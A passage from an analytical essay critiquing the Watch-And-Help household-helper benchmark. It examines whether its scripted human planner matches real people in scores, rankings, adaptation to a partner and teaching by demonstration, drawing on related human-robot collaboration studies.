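Multiplying the standard error by √30 gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Testing with a margin of half a point would therefore take about 65 tasks, and with a margin of 0.3 points about 180. If the planner's true rating is a third of a point below people's, it would not reliably pass the 0.3-point test with any number of tasks, because the gap is larger than the margin.

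The paper doesn't print the averages and standard deviations behind the other comparisons, so this table gives each gap as a fraction of the standard deviation of the differences between tasks, calculated by dividing t by √30. The intervals are approximate. A positive gap means that people did better, assuming the order of subtraction discussed above.

| Comparison | p | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
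| Steps alone | .11 | 0.30 | −0.08 to 0.67 |
| Likeness ratings | .19 | 0.25 | −0.13 to 0.62 |
| Reward with HP | .1 | 0.32 | −0.05 to 0.70 |
| Reward with Hybrid | .62 | 0.09 | −0.28 to 0.46 |
| Reward with random-goal helper | .03 | 0.43 | 0.06 to 0.80 |

The table doesn't support as sharp a division as Puig and colleagues draw when they treat the random-goal helper as the exception and the other results as agreement. The gap for HP is three-quarters the size of the gap for the random-goal helper, but the two fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold. The random-goal helper's gap of 0.43 also lies inside all four of the other intervals, so the data don't rule out a gap that large, by this measure, in any of the comparisons where the planner is supposed to match people.

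The five results are not independent, because they share the same tasks and some of the same runs. Still, if the planner were equivalent to a person, we would expect some of the gaps to favour it.

None of this establishes what margin to use, and researchers have not agreed on one for simulated people. Drug regulators do have a standard margin. As Tomek and colleagues explain, a generic drug counts as equivalent to the original when the 90% interval for the ratio between their measurements in the body falls within 0.80 to 1.25. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) compared people who assembled parts with a robot in a laboratory and in a browser. They recognised that they needed an equivalence test for perceived safety and workload, but knew of no solid way to set the margin.

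A sensible margin for a helping benchmark would depend on what the scores are for. If researchers want to detect a difference of 0.05 in reward between two helpers, an unknown error of 0.10 in each helper's score with the planner is too large. An error that is the same for every helper doesn't change their ranking. But the ranking can be wrong if the planner underrates some helpers more than others, and the results for the random-goal helper suggest that it may.

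The code's documentation lists the tasks and the planner's demonstrations but no records from the human trials, so other researchers can't use the released materials to run the missing tests.

### The same order for three unequal helpers

Puig and colleagues also report that the three helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the planner. This may matter more for a benchmark than equal scores, because people mostly use benchmarks to decide which of several systems is better.

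But three helpers can be ranked in only six orders, so a partner that ranked them at random would get the right order a sixth of the time. The random-goal helper is competent but usually wrong about what the person wants, so almost any partner with a goal of its own would rank it below the two helpers that try to infer the goal. That leaves only the order of HP and Hybrid, which a random guess would get right half the time.

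The easy comparisons are arguably also the important ones, because mistaking a harmful helper for a good one is a worse error than confusing two good ones. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) builds this idea into a measure for robot simulators called Mean Maximum Rank Violation. When a simulator ranks two systems in the wrong order, the size of the mistake is the gap between their real-world performance. The measure averages the worst mistake involving each system. The Watch-And-Help planner ranked its three helpers correctly, so it would get a perfect score of zero.

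This supports using the planner, but only to a limited extent. Once researchers have ruled out the obviously bad helpers, they compare an existing system with a slightly improved one. Testing with the planner may be useless for detecting such a small difference, even if it separates good helpers from terrible ones.

Three systems are too few to settle whether the planner would rank close competitors correctly, since even a comparison of 12 can leave much uncertainty. *AutoSim* (2026) used a simulated user to rank 12 conversational search systems and compared the result with a reference ranking from NIST, the US standards institute. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.66 for all 12 systems (95% interval 0.30 to 0.90), so about 83% of the pairs were in the same order. Among the six systems closest in quality, tau was 0.33 on the 2023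 data, with about 5 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, and 0.87 on the 2024 data, with about one pair wrong.

A correct ranking is also weak evidence that the simulated person is realistic. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 people worked with three assistants in a cooking simulator and ranked them, and the benchmark's scores for interaction quality corresponded to their preferences. Yet its simulated users spoke to the assistants much more often than people did. Premise 2 can therefore hold for a particular set of helpers even when premise 1 clearly fails in some respect. This is enough for anyone who only wants to rank those helpers. But researchers can't use the ranking as evidence that the planner is humanlike, and then trust its scores for a new helper on that basis.

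### People under the planner's conditions

The conditions in these trials made people more like the planner than they would be at home. They saw the same objects as Alice did and chose from the same actions. To open a fridge, they clicked on it and picked "open" from a menu. They could also turn or step forward with the arrow keys. The score counted steps rather than seconds, so stopping to think did not affect it.

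The team showed participants the exact goal and told them to finish as fast as possible, which is also the planner's job. People setting their own table rarely have a list specifying two plates and one wine glass, and they may decide halfway through to use water glasses instead. People at home also have reasons to do things slowly or in a favourite order, but the instruction to hurry discouraged participants from doing so.

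The people were also in an unfamiliar apartment, with only a general sense of where glasses tend to be, but the viewers still noticed that they searched differently from Alice.

People had a short tutorial and then only a few tasks. Those in the joint trial worked with each helper at least twice, but with seven or eight trials in all, they had little time to learn how it behaved. We can't tell whether they would come to rely on a good helper over several weeks or start ignoring a bad one.

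The computer controls may be the least worrying of these conditions. Hümmer and colleagues divided 29 people between a laboratory with a real robot arm and a browser version of the same assembly task, and found the same building strategies in both groups. However, dragging a part with a mouse was faster than picking it up, so they kept the two settings at the same pace by using a traffic light to signal when people could take the next part. The task also took place on a single workbench in full view, so the study doesn't show whether people search a simulated home as they would search a real one.

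Because the conditions pushed people towards the planner's way of working, the small differences in these trials probably understate how differently people would act from the planner in their own kitchens. A simulator can't easily avoid this. If people could do things that Alice can't, such as calling out to Bob from the next room, it would be hard to tell whether a difference in scores came from their decisions or from their extra options. Giving people and the planner the same controls is the right choice for comparing their decisions, but it isn't enough to show whether the planner can represent a person at home.

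### The case for "scalable and comprehensive"

Puig and colleagues call it "both scalable and comprehensive" to train helpers with the planner, test them with it on a large set of tasks, and test them again with real people on a smaller set meant to be representative. In *Thesis Defense*, an abstract of the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, Puig claims more cautiously that tests with simulated humans are "indicative" of how helpers perform with real ones.

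The best argument for the procedure is that no helper did well with the planner and then failed with people, which is the danger in testing with a program. The intervals in the table allow for HP earning much more reward with people than with the planner, but hardly any less. Hybrid had practised with Alice and could have come to depend on her quirks, but the data allow a drop of at most about 0.28 standard deviations. The trials therefore give some evidence that moving from the planner to people causes no large loss of reward, though they don't show that the two are equivalent. The evidence would be stronger if the reward didn't also include the people's own speed.

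The trials with people also exposed the most important error in the procedure. Tests with the planner alone had made the random-goal helper look worse than it was for people, and the human trials showed why. There were 90 of them, which at two seconds an action come to at most 12.5 hours of play for all three helpers. Such a short check seems worth running more of, but Puig and colleagues used only 10 episodes for the human trial in the sequel.

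The word "comprehensive" is harder to defend. The trials with people tested Alice as a partner but not as a demonstrator, since the paper reports no trial in which a helper inferred the goal from watching a real person. The sample of tasks was also less representative than it looks, with six tasks from each single activity and apparently none from the second test set, where goals mix two activities and the helper guesses the goal much less accurately. The one significant difference between people and the planner arose with a helper that had the wrong goal, so the planner's scores are most doubtful on the tasks that the human trials left out.

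The procedure works best for screening, where researchers use the planner to rule out weak helpers and then have people judge the rest. But mistakes hurt a helper's results more with the planner than with people, so screening may rule out a helper whose mistakes people could easily have worked around.

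## Replanning compared with adapting to a partner

People could work around the random-goal helper's mistakes, but the planner couldn't. Puig and colleagues correctly write that Alice "can react to any world state change caused by Bob", but this is only the simplest way of responding to a partner.

Suppose Alice wants the wine glass on the dinner table, and Bob has just picked it up and is walking towards the dishwasher. She could respond at any of three levels:

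- **Replanning.** Alice sees where the glass ends up and makes a new plan from there. It makes no difference to her why the glass moved.
- **Predicting the next move.** Alice expects the glass to end up in the dishwasher and plans around that before it happens, perhaps by getting on with the plates.
- **Inferring the goal.** Alice concludes that Bob thinks glasses belong in the dishwasher and will do the same with the next one. She changes her strategy for the whole task.

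Prediction and goal inference are forms of adaptation because Alice changes her plan in response to her partner, but replanning isn't, because she responds only to the glass.

The interactive POMDP, a mathematical framework for agents that reason about one another, makes this distinction more exact. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting on incomplete information, and the interactive version adds other agents' minds. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, use it for a helper that decides when to speak to its partner, and they test the helper in VirtualHome. An agent at each level has beliefs about the following:

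- level 0: s
- level 1: (s, b₀, g)
- level 2: (s, b₁, g)

Here s is the physical state of the world, g is the partner's goal, and b₀ and b₁ are the partner's beliefs at levels 0 and 1. A level-0 agent has beliefs about where the glass is, and a level-1 agent also has beliefs about where its partner thinks the glass is and what the partner wants to do with it. The levels could go on forever, but Ying and colleagues stop at two because people rarely reason further.

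Alice's program is at level 0, since its belief covers only objects and places. A level-0 program could still predict Bob crudely, by treating him as part of the environment and learning that glasses left on the table tend to end up in the dishwasher. Alice's program doesn't do even this, because it plans in sampled worlds in which an object stays where Alice puts it.

### The wine-glass loop

Puig and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task from their trials with people. Bob, playing the random-goal helper, wants the wine glass in the dishwasher. Alice wants it on the dinner table, along with several other objects. When the planner controls her, the episode goes roughly like this:

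1. Alice puts the glass on the table. That condition of her goal now holds, so the program drops it from the list of subgoals.
2. Bob takes the glass and puts it in the dishwasher.
3. Alice's program registers that the condition no longer holds, puts it back on the list and makes a new plan.
4. Alice fetches the glass and puts it on the table again, and Bob takes it away again.

If each round takes her ten steps, she can put the same glass on the table 25 times and still run out of time.

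The person who did this task left the glass alone and put everything else on the table first. They then went back for the glass and finished within the time limit.

This works partly because the episode ends as soon as every condition holds, so the glass has to be on the table only for a moment. In a real home, Bob would carry it off again before anyone had poured the wine. The person found a way to finish despite Bob's interference, which is an advantage over the planner, but they didn't find a way to stop him from interfering.

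The person could have broken the loop without knowing exactly what Bob wanted, by noticing that he kept taking this particular glass and predicting that he would do it again.

### Why more search wouldn't help

A better search alone would not find the person's solution. The tree search can try leaving the glass until last, but it does so in a sampled world where nobody takes glasses off tables, so the order affects only how far Alice has to walk.

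Suppose the glass is back in the dishwasher, and Alice also needs a plate from the living-room cabinet. The dishwasher is 4 steps from the table and the cabinet is 10. Alice is standing 2 steps from the dishwasher and 12 from the cabinet. The tabulated step counts include only Alice's walking and assume that Bob takes the glass off the table while she is fetching the plate.

| Order | Steps in the sampled world | Steps with Bob in the kitchen |
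|---|---|---|
| Glass, then plate | 2 + 4 + 10 + 10 = 26 | 26 + 8 = 34 |
| Plate, then glass | 12 + 10 + 4 + 4 = 30 | 30 |

The program chooses to fetch the glass first because 26 is less than 30. With more simulations it would make this choice more reliably, but the choice would still be wrong because the simulations never include the 8 extra steps.

Alice loses only four steps in this example, because the glass comes last anyway once the plate is on the table. She gets stuck if Bob takes the glass before she has made any progress with the plate and the program keeps ranking the glass first. A less accurate search might even free her sooner, because it would sometimes pick the plate by mistake.

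A programmer could break the loop with a rule such as "if somebody undoes a subgoal twice, leave it until last". Like the rule for closing containers, this would copy one thing people do. It wouldn't help Alice if a helper got in her way differently.

### How often the goals conflict

Puig and colleagues found conflicts between Alice and the random-goal helper in 40% of episodes overall, and in 65% of episodes for two of the five activities, Put Groceries and Set Meal.

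The goal definitions probably explain the higher rate. Seven foods and drinks go in the fridge in the groceries activity. All seven go on the dinner table in the meal activity, and five go on the coffee table when Alice is reading. Plates, forks and glasses can go only on the dinner table or in the dishwasher. A helper with a random goal is therefore more likely to have the wrong destination for the apple than for the fork.

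These rates also suggest that the average difference between people and the planner understates the difference when goals conflict. If people have no advantage in the 60% of episodes without a conflict, their advantage in the other 40% must be two and a half times the average.

Helpers that infer the goal can cause the same trouble. On the second test set, Bob often infers a goal that is partly wrong, and he sometimes carries off an object that Alice needs. Puig and colleagues attribute the planning helper's weaker results there to its poorer guesses about the goal. They are surely right, but part of the loss may also come from Alice, who can't work around a wrong guess as a person would.

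### Does the planner adapt when Bob opens a cupboard?

This account arguably understates what the planner can do. Alice does learn what is in the cupboards that Bob opens in front of her, which is how even a helper that acts at random can speed her up.

But Alice's program would respond in the same way if a draught had blown the cupboard open. A person would also learn from Bob's having opened it. If he looks in the fridge, takes nothing and goes on to the next cupboard, he is probably searching the kitchen, so the person can search the living room. The random helper has no intentions to work out, but it can still help the planner, so this benefit can't depend on understanding one's partner.

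The program learns only from what Alice sees, so Bob can also leave it with false beliefs, as he does when he takes the apple from the cabinet while she isn't looking. Even successful help can have this effect. Suppose Alice has seen a wine glass in the living-room cabinet, and Bob moves it to the dinner table, where she wants it, while she is in another room. In her program's belief the glass is still in the cabinet, so she goes to fetch it. She finds the cabinet empty and may then search the home for the glass until she next sees the table.

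People would make some of these mistakes too, and a helper can reduce them by tracking what its partner has seen. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) compared two robot planners in simulations of six kitchen layouts. The planner that accounted for the partner's field of view needed an average of 152 actions to finish the task, compared with 165 for the other. Alice is a reasonable partner for testing this skill because she forms false beliefs the same way people do, by being out of the room.

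### When people give way to a robot

People worked with the random-goal helper in only 30 episodes of the Watch-And-Help trials. Experiments with robots provide more evidence on when people change their plans for a partner.

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) had people carry a table out of a room with a robot, which they did online by clicking buttons and watching videos of the result. The robot could go through the door either facing it or facing away. Facing the door was better because the robot could see where it was going, but the participants didn't know this, and the researchers kept only those who had chosen to have the robot face away. If the partners tried to turn the table in different directions, it didn't move.

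Each of the 69 participants worked with one of three robots. The first always insisted on facing the door. The second used cross-training, swapping roles with the person to learn their preference and then following it. The third estimated how willing the person was to change and insisted only as long as it seemed worth trying.

To make this estimate, the robot used the bounded-memory adaptation model. In this model, people act on their memory of the last few steps (three in this experiment). When they see the robot following a different plan, they switch to it with probability α and keep to their own with probability 1 − α. Because a new partner's α is unknown, the robot starts with five equally likely values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each time the person refuses to switch, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

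After one refusal, the five probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, ignoring a small allowance for random behaviour. The average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. At some point, the robot does better by giving way.

With this robot, 57% of people ended up carrying the table the robot's way, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = .036). Everyone adapted to the robot that always kept to its own way, because they could not finish otherwise.

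Alice never takes up Bob's plan, so in this model her α is 0. Of the people who worked with the robot that was willing to give way, 43% also kept to their own plan. In a follow-up experiment, 43 people did the task in two rounds, and only 13% of those who kept to their plan in the first round changed their minds in the second. A partner that never adapts is therefore arguably a fair model of nearly half of people.

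However, these people were stubborn because they were predicting what their partner would do, which Alice can't. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, and 79% of those who had held out over the table held out again. One explained that the robot had given way in the earlier task, "so I stood my ground". Nobody held out to the end against the robot that never gave way, whereas Alice is equally stubborn with every helper.

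A separate experiment shows how much the robot's behaviour affects whether people adapt to it. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, had 51 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The researchers asked which bottle people wanted first and then made the other one the better choice for the robot. When the robot followed the joystick, only 2 of 17 people changed bottles. When it pushed towards the other bottle but would give in if people resisted, 12 of 16 went along with it in at least one of three trials.

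People mostly keep to their own plan when a helper does what they want, and so does the planner. This fits the Watch-And-Help results, in which people and the planner differed most clearly when the helper had the wrong goal.

People can also adapt without adopting their partner's plan. The person in the wine-glass example never agreed that the glass belonged in the dishwasher. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) call this partial adaptation in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their example, a robot reaches for a bottle and knocks a bin off the table, and in the next round the person moves the bin out of the robot's way. The person wants the same thing as before, but their expectations of the robot have changed. In an experiment with people, a robot that planned for partial adaptation did significantly better than robots designed on the assumption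 that people would completely adopt the robot's plan.

Adapting to a partner can also fail. In a 30-person pilot of the table experiment, the person and the robot kept switching to each other's plan at the same moment in 23% of cases. The robot's model covered only the previous step, so when people went back to their original plan, the robot interpreted this as giving way. Alice will never get into loops of this kind, but a planner partner with a poor model of its helper could.

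### Dividing the chores

Carrying a table through a door leaves people with two options, to insist or to give way. Household chores leave them many more.

*Simulation theory of mind for heterogeneous human-robot teams* describes a person setting a table with two robots. When the person and one robot both choose to place the cup, the robot asks about it and the person lets the robot do it. Later, the person and the other robot both choose the teapot, and the person keeps the job while the robot backs off. This single demonstration shows two responses that Alice doesn't have. She can't discuss who does what, and her program never leaves an unmet subgoal to someone else.

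When people can decide how to share the work, they do it in very different ways. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people and a robot worked together on figures such as a tree and a man. The system always gave seven activities to each when it assigned the work, but people who could state their preferences did 8.7 on average, and no two followed the same pattern. Some took one figure and told the robot to do the other. All but two participants preferred having this control.

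Once people have divided up the work, they expect their partner to respect the division. Participants in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) disliked an AI partner that intruded on tasks they had set aside for themselves. Alice, the scripted human, doesn't set anything aside, so if Bob, the helper, takes the plate she was about to pick up, his score will only improve.

The division can also change as people get to know a helper. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot over three weeks. At first, several asked passers-by to move, but they later let the robot ask in noisy or crowded places, where its voice worked better than theirs. A robot guide differs from a household helper, but people who live with a helper for months will probably change what they leave to it in much the same way. An episode of 250 steps is far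 too short for such a change.

### Which way the error runs

When the helper is bad, tests with the planner understate how often the pair would succeed if a person replaced the planner. But the person's success can make the helper look better than it is.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps without a helper and earns a reward of 0.60. With a helper that has the wrong goal, the planner loops until the time limit and scores −1. A person works around the helper, finishes in 120 steps and scores 0.52. The planner's score predicts the person's score very poorly. But the person would have scored higher alone, and succeeded only by making up for the helper's mistakes.

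The 20 extra steps are also only part of this effort, because the benchmark doesn't count the time somebody spends watching Bob, working out what he is trying to do and deciding what to leave until later.

Other studies suggest that team scores often don't reflect what people do to accommodate a partner. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played Overcooked with an AI partner gradually took over a larger share of the deliveries, with no visible change in team performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams had to pass through a series of rings, with different members controlling different movements. People made significantly more control actions with an AI teammate than in all-human teams, although the AI was about as active as a human teammate. The researchers suggest that people were compensating for what they saw as the AI's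 shortcomings, and that the extra actions may have made coordination worse.

Some of this work is easy to overlook even when you are watching for it. *Helping or watching it happen* describes a man playing a turn-taking game with a robot. The robot nudged two balls out of place as it withdrew its hand, and he put them back, though the game didn't require it. None of these studies involved household chores, so they don't show how much effort of this kind went into the Watch-And-Help trials.

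People may also trust a robot less if it never adapts to them. In the bottle experiment, the robot that always went for its own choice got the best results, because it reached the better bottle every time. But people trusted it less than the robot that could give in (p = .010), whereas Alice would keep working with either.

The planner could also make a helper look better than it would be with people. A person who sees Bob heading for the plates may leave them to him, which helps only if he brings them. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), pairs of language-model agents did simulated household tasks, and telling an agent to predict its partner's next action lowered success in nearly all settings. Alice avoids this risk because she fetches whatever is still missing, without relying on Bob to bring it. The Watch-And-Help trials showed no sign that people did worse than the planner because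 they relied on the helper, but the trials were too short to rule it out.

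## Why the planner never teaches, and what people do when watched

People can work around a helper that has misunderstood them, or try to correct the misunderstanding. Someone who sees that a helper is watching might first fetch the object that best reveals their goal, or put a glass on the table slowly and in full view. This is teaching by action, which means choosing actions partly to show an observer one's goal.

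Efficient action also reveals information. If Alice carries a fork to the table, anyone watching learns that she probably wants forks there. But her program would have made the same choice in an empty home, whereas a teacher picks up the fork because somebody will draw that conclusion. Speech can convey the same information, but teaching by action also gets part of the chore done, so the only extra work is the difference in steps between the clearest way and the quickest.

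Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, give the example of a father who ties his daughter's shoes while showing her how. He uses what they call instrumental planning to get the shoes tied and belief-directed planning to help her learn. Alice's planning is purely instrumental because her program keeps no record of what Bob believes.

### The plate or the fork

Suppose Alice wants one plate and one fork on the dinner table. Bob knows that she wants one plate and either one fork or one wine glass, and he considers the two goals equally likely. All the objects are equally far away.

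Alice's program has no reason to prefer either order, so it fetches the plate first half of the time. It would do the same if she wanted the glass. When Bob sees her fetch a plate, Bayes' rule gives

P(fork goal | plate first) = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

Bob has watched her grab the plate and carry it to the table, and he still thinks her two possible goals are equally likely. If she had started with the fork, he would have known her goal at once. A person who wants him to understand will always start with the fork, which takes no extra steps because she needs the fork anyway.

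Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, put this kind of choice into a formula. Their model teacher imagines an observer who expects efficient action and works out what that observer would conclude from each possible course of action. The teacher then chooses each course with probability

P(course | goal) = P(observer infers goal | course)^α ÷ (sum of the same term over all courses)

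where α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest option. In the example, the observer gives the fork goal a probability of 0.5 after a plate, 1 after a fork and 0 after a glass. With α = 1, the teacher starts with the fork in 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, of cases. With α = 2 the share rises to 0.8, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

Objects are rarely all the same distance away, so teaching usually means taking a longer route. Suppose that starting with the fork adds two steps to Alice's route. If she starts with the plate, Bob has to guess, and a wrong guess adds 12 steps for the pair. He guesses wrong half the time, so starting with the plate adds six steps on average, and the fork is the better choice. Alice's program would tend to choose the plate, because it compares only the lengths of her own routes. If the detour took eight steps instead of two, the plate would be the better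 choice for a person as well.

### When acting as if alone is a mistake

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the general version of this argument. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and works out what reward it serves. These methods usually assume that the person acts as well as possible for the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that a person who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot teaches it less well than one who shows it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot is still on the hot plate.

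The situation can be modeled as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows those preferences. In the simplest case, the human acts first while the robot learns, and then the robot acts alone. The human gets no separate reward for teaching, but has a reason to teach because they share the reward the robot earns later.

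In their worked example, a paperclip is worth w to the human and a staple is worth 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A human with w = 0.49 likes staples very slightly better. The robot expects the human to act efficiently, so if it sees two staples, it concludes only that w is below 0.5.

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
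|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone acting alone would make two staples and gain 0.02. When the robot is watching, the same choice loses them more than four points, because the robot mistakes a slight preference for a strong one.

The same arithmetic gives the range of w in which the human should depart from efficient action. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − w), and the mixed choice is always worth 51, so the human should switch to one of each once w exceeds 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, they should keep making one of each until w reaches about 0.55. A person acting alone would make one of each only if w were exactly 0.5.

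Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting as if alone is not always the human's best choice, even when the robot expects the human to act that way. It is the best choice if the detour to the fork drawer is long enough. They also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid, using 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The efficient demonstrator typically went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there. The instructive demonstrator could also visit a second good spot, and the robot learned significantly more from it on all three measures.

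A program played the human in that experiment too, so the result shows that teaching would help but not whether people do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that people will teach, at least once they have experience with systems that learn from demonstrations.

### What people do when asked to show

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. One group in each experiment did a task, and the other showed it to somebody.

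In the first experiment, people moved across a grid towards one of three goals. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The "show" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. To reach one of the goals, people had to go both up and to the right. Going up first made this goal clearer, because going right first could also have led to a goal in the lower right-hand corner. The show group took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for the do group (p < .001). The show group did this even though the partner would eventually see them reach the goal.

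Some of them also swerved on the way to the lower right-hand goal, though the model had not predicted this. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have swerved to make the last stretch look more direct.

In the second experiment, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points when stepped on, which made eight possible combinations. Everyone knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own route. The show group also earned whatever points a partner won on a different grid after watching them. The do group took efficient routes. The show group wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth between colours. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the do group.

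This wandering helped even a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which is built on the assumption that people act efficiently. When Ho and colleagues fed it the routes, it generally recovered the true values better from the show group.

The show group's routes also helped human learners. For *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues showed new observers 464 of these demonstrations and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for routes from the show group. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from how the demonstrators moved.

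Teaching carried an unusually small penalty in the tile experiment, because neither extra steps nor safe tiles reduced what people earned. The two groups earned about the same for their own routes. In Watch-And-Help every step lowers the score, so people would have less reason to go back and forth, though starting with the fork could still leave the score almost unchanged.

### How well people teach a machine

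People who want to teach a robot may not be good at it. When they teach another person, they can imagine what they would conclude in the learner's place, but a robot may learn in a way that few people would guess. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that doing a task nearly perfectly could be easier for people than teaching it perfectly, because teaching requires them to think about how the robot learns.

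Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, found that demonstrations that complete a task can still differ greatly in how well they teach a robot. They had 20 novices demonstrate how to pick up objects. Ten first trained with a headset display that marked a good path, grip and speed, while the other ten practised just as much without it. The researchers then removed the display, checked that every new demonstration completed the task, and trained a separate robot controller on each person's demonstrations. On simple blocks, the average success rate was 63 percentage points higher for robots that learned from the trained group. Two months later, without a refresher, the trained group's advantage was still 24 points on a task with an obstacle and 39 points on unfamiliar fruit.

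These lessons were about how to move a gripper, which is a different problem from conveying that one wants forks rather than glasses. But the untrained group had plenty of practice, so the results still suggest that practice alone doesn't make people good teachers.

The result also suggests that scripted demonstrators have an advantage. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, varying the path, the grip or the timing cut the robot's success by 70 points on average, even though every demonstration worked. A program can repeat itself consistently, which people have to learn to do. A robot may therefore find it easy to learn from a program that isn't trying to teach, and a robot that does well with such a program may struggle with ordinary people.

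### Why Watch-And-Help couldn't reveal teaching

The planner's solo demonstrations in the Watch stage contain no teaching, but they are easy to read. Puig and colleagues tried giving the goal-inference network different views of the demonstration:

| What the network receives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The last observation only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The state of the home at every step | 0.85 | 0.96 |
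| Alice's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With Alice's actions as input, the network recovers almost the entire goal on the first test set. This is plausible because she finishes the chore in front of the observer and does almost nothing else. An observer needs little teaching to infer the goal when every object a person picks up is part of it.

A person would do things unrelated to the goal, making their demonstration harder to interpret than the planner's, but they might also make it easier by emphasising what mattered. The benchmark can't show which effect is larger, because no helper watched a person's demonstration.

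Teaching could matter more in the Help stage, where Bob may be acting on a wrong goal. But the helpers in the trials with people kept the same goal for the whole episode. Suppose a person saw Bob put a wine glass in the dishwasher, took it out and placed it on the table in front of him. A human helper would probably understand that the glass belonged on the table, but Bob would keep the same goal, and the person would have used up several steps.

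In that situation the best choice is not to teach. The argument from the paperclip example depends on a robot that changes its behaviour because of what it sees, and these helpers didn't. Being told to hurry also gave people less reason to teach. Even excellent teachers would have had good reason to act as if they were working alone or to avoid Bob, as the person with the wine glass did. So we can't infer from the similar scores for people and the planner how people would treat a helper that can learn from them.

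Puig and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They call for helpers that revise their idea of the goal during the task, and give the example of Alice correcting Bob's mistake, which is a sign that he has the wrong goal. The planner can produce that sign by accident, as it does in the wine-glass loop. In Online Watch-And-Help, where the helper infers the goal as it works, a deliberate signal could finally make a difference.

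### When it is safer to expect no teaching

If people teach and the planner doesn't, a helper that learned from the planner will misinterpret what people do. How much this matters depends on which way the helper is wrong.

In an extended version of the dinner table example, Alice might also want only a plate. Bob considers all three goals equally likely, and Alice fetches a plate first. His conclusion about her goal depends on how he thinks she chooses her actions.

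| Bob's assumption | Plate only | Plate and fork | Plate and glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice acts efficiently | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice is teaching | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher who wanted a fork would have started with the fork, so if Bob expects teaching, he rules out both of the larger goals. Suppose Alice is actually the planner and wants a plate and a fork. Half the time she starts with the plate, and Bob becomes certain of the wrong goal. When she then fetches the fork, he can't explain it. If he had expected efficient action, he would not have ruled out the larger goals, and he would have learned her goal when she fetched the fork.

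The opposite error, where Bob expects efficient action but Alice is teaching, is milder. If Alice starts with a plate because she wants only a plate, Bob still correctly judges that goal the most likely, but he is less sure than he could be.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a similar example about walking on grass, and prove that the pattern holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same reward. They call a person literal if they simply pursue the goal, and a robot literal if it expects this. The proof takes two steps:

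1. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal person, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as a change that makes things no worse with such a robot.
2. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, because the literal robot is by definition the best response to a literal person.

It follows that a person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does with a robot that expects teaching. The literal robot is therefore the safer choice when a designer doesn't know which kind of person it will work with.

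Milli and Dragan then checked this against the coloured-tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*. A robot that wrongly expected teaching did significantly worse than a literal robot, which wrongly expected efficient action. The literal robot even did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly so. One reason may be that some of those people hardly taught. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%. They note that the real drop was larger, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

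This is a good defence of a planner that never teaches. Helpers trained on its demonstrations learn to expect efficient action, and with people that is a safer mistake than expecting to be taught. If the defence holds, these helpers lose little by never seeing a demonstration meant to teach.

For a household helper, the weak point of the proof is its first step, which assumes that a person's attempts to teach do no harm. People can misjudge what a machine needs, as the novices who trained robots for Sun and colleagues did. A network trained only on Alice's demonstrations may also be unable to interpret somebody who picks up a fork, puts it back and picks it up again.

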